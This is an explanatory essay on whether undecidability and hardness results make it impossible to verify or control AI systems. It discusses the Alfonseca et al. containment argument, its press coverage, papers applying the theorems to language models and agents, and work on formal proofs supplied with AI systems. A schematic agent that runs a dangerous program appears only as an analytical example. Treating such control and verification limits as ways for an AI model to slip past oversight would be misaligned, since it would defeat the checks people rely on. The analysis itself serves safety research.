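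Alfonseca and colleagues set formal verification aside, arguing that it works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas superintelligent machines would be written in Turing-complete languages and would take the state of the world as input. But a Turing-complete language does not rule out verification. seL4 is written in C, which is as expressive as any other language given enough memory, and it could be verified because its designers kept it small and wrote it with the proof in mind. It is much harder to say whether anyone could do the same for a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, the paper's examples, and Theorem 1 does not settle the question.

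Assumption 2 is meant to extend the limit on predicting programs in general to a single machine, since a machine that can run any program seems to be as unpredictable as the programs it can run. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary, and the programs that help solve them will mostly finish. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER responds that people could in principle carry out any program by hand, but nobody calls them unpredictable in principle for that reason.

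### A particular program can be universal

A good answer to CSER's reply is that studying one program at a time does not avoid the problem if that program will run whatever its input describes. A universal machine is itself a particular program, and so is HaltHarm. In the proof of Theorem 1, R is HaltHarm throughout, and only the input (T, I) changes. The proof therefore shows more than the theorem states. Even a checker built only for HaltHarm, by people who understand every line of that program, cannot be right about all of its inputs.

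Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, develop this point for AI agents, which they model as a fixed decision-maker that asks a computer to run programs and reads the results. Their key example is an agent with a very simple routine:

1. Ask the computer to run a program p on the user's input x.
2. If p ever returns a result, ask the computer to run a dangerous program q.
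3. Stop.

The program p is itself harmless. If p is universal, deciding whether the agent will run q on input x amounts to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. No algorithm can decide this for every x or list all the inputs on which the agent is safe.

This is a result about infinitely many inputs. Franco and Gershenson point out that there are only finitely many inputs up to any given length, so a finite table of correct answers for them exists. No program can produce such a table for every length, however. They also note that the safety of a single agent is a single proposition, which someone might in principle prove. For instance, if we replace x with a program that we know never halts, we know that the agent is safe on that input.

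The result also requires the harm to depend on how an arbitrary computation turns out. This agent meets that requirement because it always runs p on x and runs q as soon as p finishes. Assumption 2 requires only that R be *able* to simulate any program, which is not enough. For example, an interpreter might run any program it receives but only be able to print the output on a screen. It is universal, but if we assume that printed text cannot harm anyone, it is harmless on every input. A program that harmed people first and started the interpreter afterwards would also be universal, but harmful on every input. Harm is decidable in both cases because the answer is the same for all inputs.

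The seL4 kernel is a more practical example. Applications of any kind can run on it, and no general method can predict what they will all do. Yet there is a proof that the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, whatever calls they make, including malicious ones. The proof doesn't cover what an application does with the access it has been granted, so an AI running on a verified kernel could still do harm through that access.

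So a machine's ability to run any program does not by itself make its behavior undecidable. But a designer who relies on this has to show, for every input the machine may receive, that it won't run harmful programs or that running them would have no harmful effect. If strangers can choose those inputs, the awkward cases may arise in practice. CSER concedes that showing this may be difficult. Its reply concerns only impossibility in principle, and it calls complex programs with unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

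### Press versions of the claim

The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, went further than the paper. It stated that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible" and gave the narrower result, that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, only near the end. Two of the paper's authors, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin.

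Besides predicting harm, control can mean limiting a machine's hardware, cutting its connections, rewarding it for good behavior or giving it acceptable goals. Alfonseca and colleagues review such methods, which they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and describe scenarios in which the methods could fail. But Theorem 1 is only about predicting harm, so it doesn't show whether these methods would work.

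In the release, Rahwan explains the difficulty differently. He says a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and no one could then tell whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. In his view, this makes the algorithm unusable. A time limit would remove the ambiguity if Control treated a missing answer as a refusal, but Control would again reject some safe programs.

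The paper's discussion is more cautious than its title or the press release. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They write that it is not obvious whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligent machine, and that this question cannot be answered with computability theory.

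In October 2026 a Ukrainian news site published a Russian-language article called *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been proved mathematically"). It credits the finding to an unnamed study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, the journal that published Rice's paper in 1953. The article correctly describes Rice's theorem as a result about arbitrary code, but infers from it that nobody can prove mathematically that an AI will always behave safely. This inference fails because, as CSER explained in 2021, a theorem about all programs does not rule out a proof about one of them.

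## Whether the limits reach language models and AI agents

Since 2024, several authors have applied the same theorems to language models and AI agents. They conclude that no general method can certify that such a system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. Whether the theorems apply depends on whether the system in question is the neural network alone or the agent built around it.

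### The network and the agent around it

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and calculates with numbers of fixed precision. Cui, Wei and He point out in *Position* (2026) that this makes the model a fixed function on a finite set of inputs.

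Rice's theorem does not apply to such a function. To learn whether the network ever behaves in a certain way, one could try every input, provided one can recognize the behavior when it occurs. In practice, there are too many inputs to try. A prompt of 1,000 tokens fills only a page or two, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000^1,000 such prompts, or about 10^4,699. A trillion computers that each tried a trillion prompts a second would need more than 10^4,667 years to try them all.

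People rarely use the network without other software, which selects the network's input once a conversation outgrows the context window. Cui and colleagues argue that this software has more effect than the network on what the system can compute. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, can replace the older text with a short summary. The system's memory then stays the same size however long the conversation gets. Because the system has only finitely many possible states, whether any conversation leads it to produce a forbidden word is still decidable in principle.

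Other software keeps the whole text, feeds the beginning of it to the network, adds each new token at the end and drops one from the front. The memory is now as long as the input. We can still determine what the system does on any single input, since it must either stop or repeat itself. But no program can decide, for every system of this kind, whether *some* input makes it produce the forbidden word. Suppose a system checks whether its input is a complete record of a machine M running until it halts, and produces the word exactly when the record is correct. Some input makes this system produce the word if and only if M halts.

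If an agent's software can run Python programs and its memory can grow, the agent is Turing-complete whatever network it contains. Rice's theorem then applies to the class of such agents. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that even without tools, a transformer, the usual type of network in language models, can imitate any Turing machine without growing in size, provided its context window is long enough for the memory the machine uses. No deployed model has an unlimited context window.

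### Why checking a network is hard

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never passes a misaligned system, a complete checker never refuses an aligned one, and a tractable checker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

For Turing-complete systems, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models with fixed context windows are not Turing-complete, and relies on a result about NP-hardness for them. NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. For instance, a completed sudoku is easy to check, even if the puzzle is hard to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that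 no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking whether any input makes a neural network produce a given output is NP-hard. Their networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or 0 if the sum is negative. Such a network can encode a logic puzzle. If x, y and z are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes ReLU(1 − x − y − z) outputs 1 when all three are 0, and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 therefore means that the condition "x or y or z" fails. Replacing x with 1 − x expresses "not x". A network that adds up the outputs of one such unit per condition gives 0 if and only if its inputs satisfy every condition. Determining whether any input of 0s and 1s makes the network output 0 therefore solves the puzzle, and solving puzzles of this kind is NP-hard.

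This result applies to the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every method that is always right will be slow on some networks, but it may be fast on the ones people use. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) proves a similar hardness result and calls safety-critical AI a logical impossibility, arguing that people use AI precisely where they cannot list every way it might fail. Yet Agarwal considers exact solvers practical for moderate-sized networks, including embedded controllers and some safety-critical classifiers.

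Agarwal's second barrier is statistical. Suppose a system has one setting, θ, and reads a number between 0 and 1, answering 1 if the number is above θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A tester who tries no number in that gap cannot tell them apart, and must reject both to avoid passing the misaligned one. A tester who tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would have to reject every aligned system.

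Agarwal states this result for all tractable checkers, but it holds only for those that see only a system's answers. The proof assumes that two systems with the same test answers must receive the same verdict, which need not be true if the checker also sees how they work. For example, a checker that can read the program can look up θ. The three demands still conflict, however, because the conflict already follows from NP-hardness if P ≠ NP.

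Agarwal also describes what is possible when one of the demands is dropped. Without tractability, exact solvers can give correct answers, though their running time may grow exponentially. Without soundness, one can collect statistical evidence, which is all that current alignment evaluations provide. Without completeness, a checker can certify a system for a limited range of inputs.

Agarwal tried the last option on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method, interval bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and computes a range that contains every possible output. This range can be too large to prove anything, like the sets of configurations that the Busy Beaver Challenge used. The method certified regions covering up to 49% of the square of inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or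 more. An exact solver could settle the question for a network this small.

### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Rice's theorem in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), first released in 2024 as the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume there is a "judge", a program that reads an AI's input and output and determines whether the output is acceptable. No program can tell, for every AI, whether all its outputs would pass. But developers can start from a few components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways proved to keep the result acceptable. This method can produce infinitely many aligned systems, and a program could list them all.

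The simplest construction is a filter. The judge examines the model's output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed, acceptable answer. This works for any model that always halts, and nobody has to predict what the model will do.

Agents are harder because they call a model in a loop that may never end, and if it doesn't, the judge may have no final output to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want to force every agent to halt, for example with a step counter. They point out that halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the agent aligned. Even decidability requires a limit on input length, since programs that always halt can still have undecidable properties when there are infinitely many possible inputs.

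They also suggest a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward for continuing. Unlike a counter, a penalty guarantees halting only if the agent actually maximises its reward minus the penalty. By their own argument, no general checker can determine whether an arbitrary agent does so.

Real computers have finite memory, so one might object that undecidability never arises for them. Melo and colleagues reply that checking every state of one computer would take a much larger computer, which would itself need an even larger one to check it. This is a good argument against exhaustive checking, but not against proofs about a program, which can be far shorter than a list of its states.

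The construction depends mostly on the judge. In an example from Melo and colleagues, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and the judge only has to check that the output lies between 0 and 1. The harm from an agent that sends emails and runs code depends on what happens afterwards, so the judge would have to predict the agent's effects on the world. Some systems also have no safe fixed answer. For example, an insulin pump that does nothing can kill its user.

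Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to block harmful outputs from language models but offer no guarantee.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita replied in June 2026 that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not solve the problem. He accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though deciding it may be impractical. But in 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can tell, for every statement in a basic logical language, whether it is true of all finite structures. The proof also uses records of runs, since a finite table can hold a machine's complete run only if the machine halts. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can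 certify safety across all possible finite hardware.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem allows structures of any size and covers every statement in the language. Engineers usually know how much memory a system can have, so the number of cases is finite, though enormous. They also need to prove only the statements they care about. Some of these have short proofs that cover every size, such as the proof for the three-state machine that sweeps over a row of 1s.

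Gumbau Mezquita's second claim is about systems that rewrite themselves. He models the rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that, under certain conditions, no program can tell in every case whether a program and its successor have the same status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. This is Rice's theorem applied to a new property. He concludes that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. A safety certificate could then last only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

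This does not follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, "safe" means halting on every input, and the rule produces successors that never halt on any input other than 0, so no successor is safe. It is undecidable whether the rule preserves a program's status, but only because it is undecidable whether the current version is safe. If we know that the current version is safe, we also know that the next one is not.

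The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose that "safe" means answering 0 to the input 0, and that each new version does with an input *n* what the old version did with *n* + 1. The next version is then safe only if the current version answers 0 to the input 1. Knowing the current version's answer to the input 0 does not help us predict its answer to the input 1, and no general method can predict it.

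But this is again a result about all programs. A heating controller might rewrite its timetable every night and still never set the temperature above 25 degrees, because every setting passes through a limiter that it cannot rewrite. A single proof about the limiter covers all future versions of the controller. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if developers restrict the changes a system can make, but says the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. He also considers making a system stop after each change until somebody checks the new version. Developers can do this whenever they control the release of a new model, though it takes time.

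His third claim is that a checker able to assess a general AI must itself be a general AI that rewrites itself, so it needs a checker too, and so on without end. He applies this to proposals for AI systems to supervise one another, where the worry is reasonable because nobody has proved that the supervising models are reliable. The argument doesn't apply to formal verification, because a small proof checker that never changes can confirm proofs about Turing-complete programs. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem that limited checkers can always be evaded assumes that the checkers see only finitely many of a system's responses, so it doesn't cover checkers that read the system's code.

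### Proofs supplied with the system

The theorems don't prevent a developer from supplying a proof that a system has a required property. A formal proof is a finite list of steps, so checking one always finishes, whereas searching for one may not. A regulator who admits only systems with a valid proof is using a one-sided checker, which may reject a system that has the property but lacks a proof.

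Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable general AI. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

With AI, proofs about ordinary software take much less work than they did when the seL4 microkernel was verified. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

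In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of proof in Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Both projects verified the code that the processor runs, so their proofs do not depend on a compiler.

Such a proof covers only the software it describes. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, presented an AI-written version of the compression library zlib with a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes running many test inputs through a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified software underneath it. The proof checker can also be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked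 in Lean* (2026) mentions a past bug in Lean that undermined its soundness. Running a proof through several independently written checkers reduces this risk.

A proof also depends on the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. *SWE-Proof* (2026) offers some evidence from a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real programming problems. A quarter of the solutions that passed the usual tests were wrong on some input. A correct formal specification raised the model's success rate from 85% to 95%, but a structured description in ordinary English did not fix the errors that the tests had missed.

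### Specifying harm

Requiring proofs may make AI systems less general. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system that has to prove each action safe cannot take a safe action if the proof is too complex. How much generality would be lost is an empirical question, and AI provers should reduce the loss by finding proofs that people would not have found. But the successes so far are with conventional software, and nobody has proved anything comparable about the behavior of a large language model.

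A deeper objection is that nobody has a formal specification of harm in an open world. A specification such as "decompression returns the original data" fits in a few lines of Lean and refers only to things inside the computer. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same help could now be dangerous, although neither the AI nor its output has changed. Großmann also argues that people disagree about what they value, that their values change, and that widespread use of AI may itself change them. He concludes that the guarantees of Guaranteed Safe AI are only as good as the specification and world model behind them.

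This objection is strongest against a single proof that an AI will never do harm. Developers can still specify and prove narrower properties, such as that an agent cannot open a network connection without permission. Such a proof would be useful even without an agreed definition of harm.

Großmann's November 2026 paper has a sweeping title, but he makes limited use of the undecidability and hardness theorems. He cites Agarwal and Yao, and a 2026 proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer can take an exponential amount of memory. He calls these "general worst-case results" and says they don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. In his view, they limit the prospects for a general procedure that certifies alignment in open-ended use, but narrow, well-specified goals remain achievable under restricted conditions.

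He bases much of his case that alignment is unsolvable on other grounds, such as the imperfect goals used in training and the harm that rare failures can do when millions of people use a system. He defends worst-case analysis only for general guarantees, which must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones.
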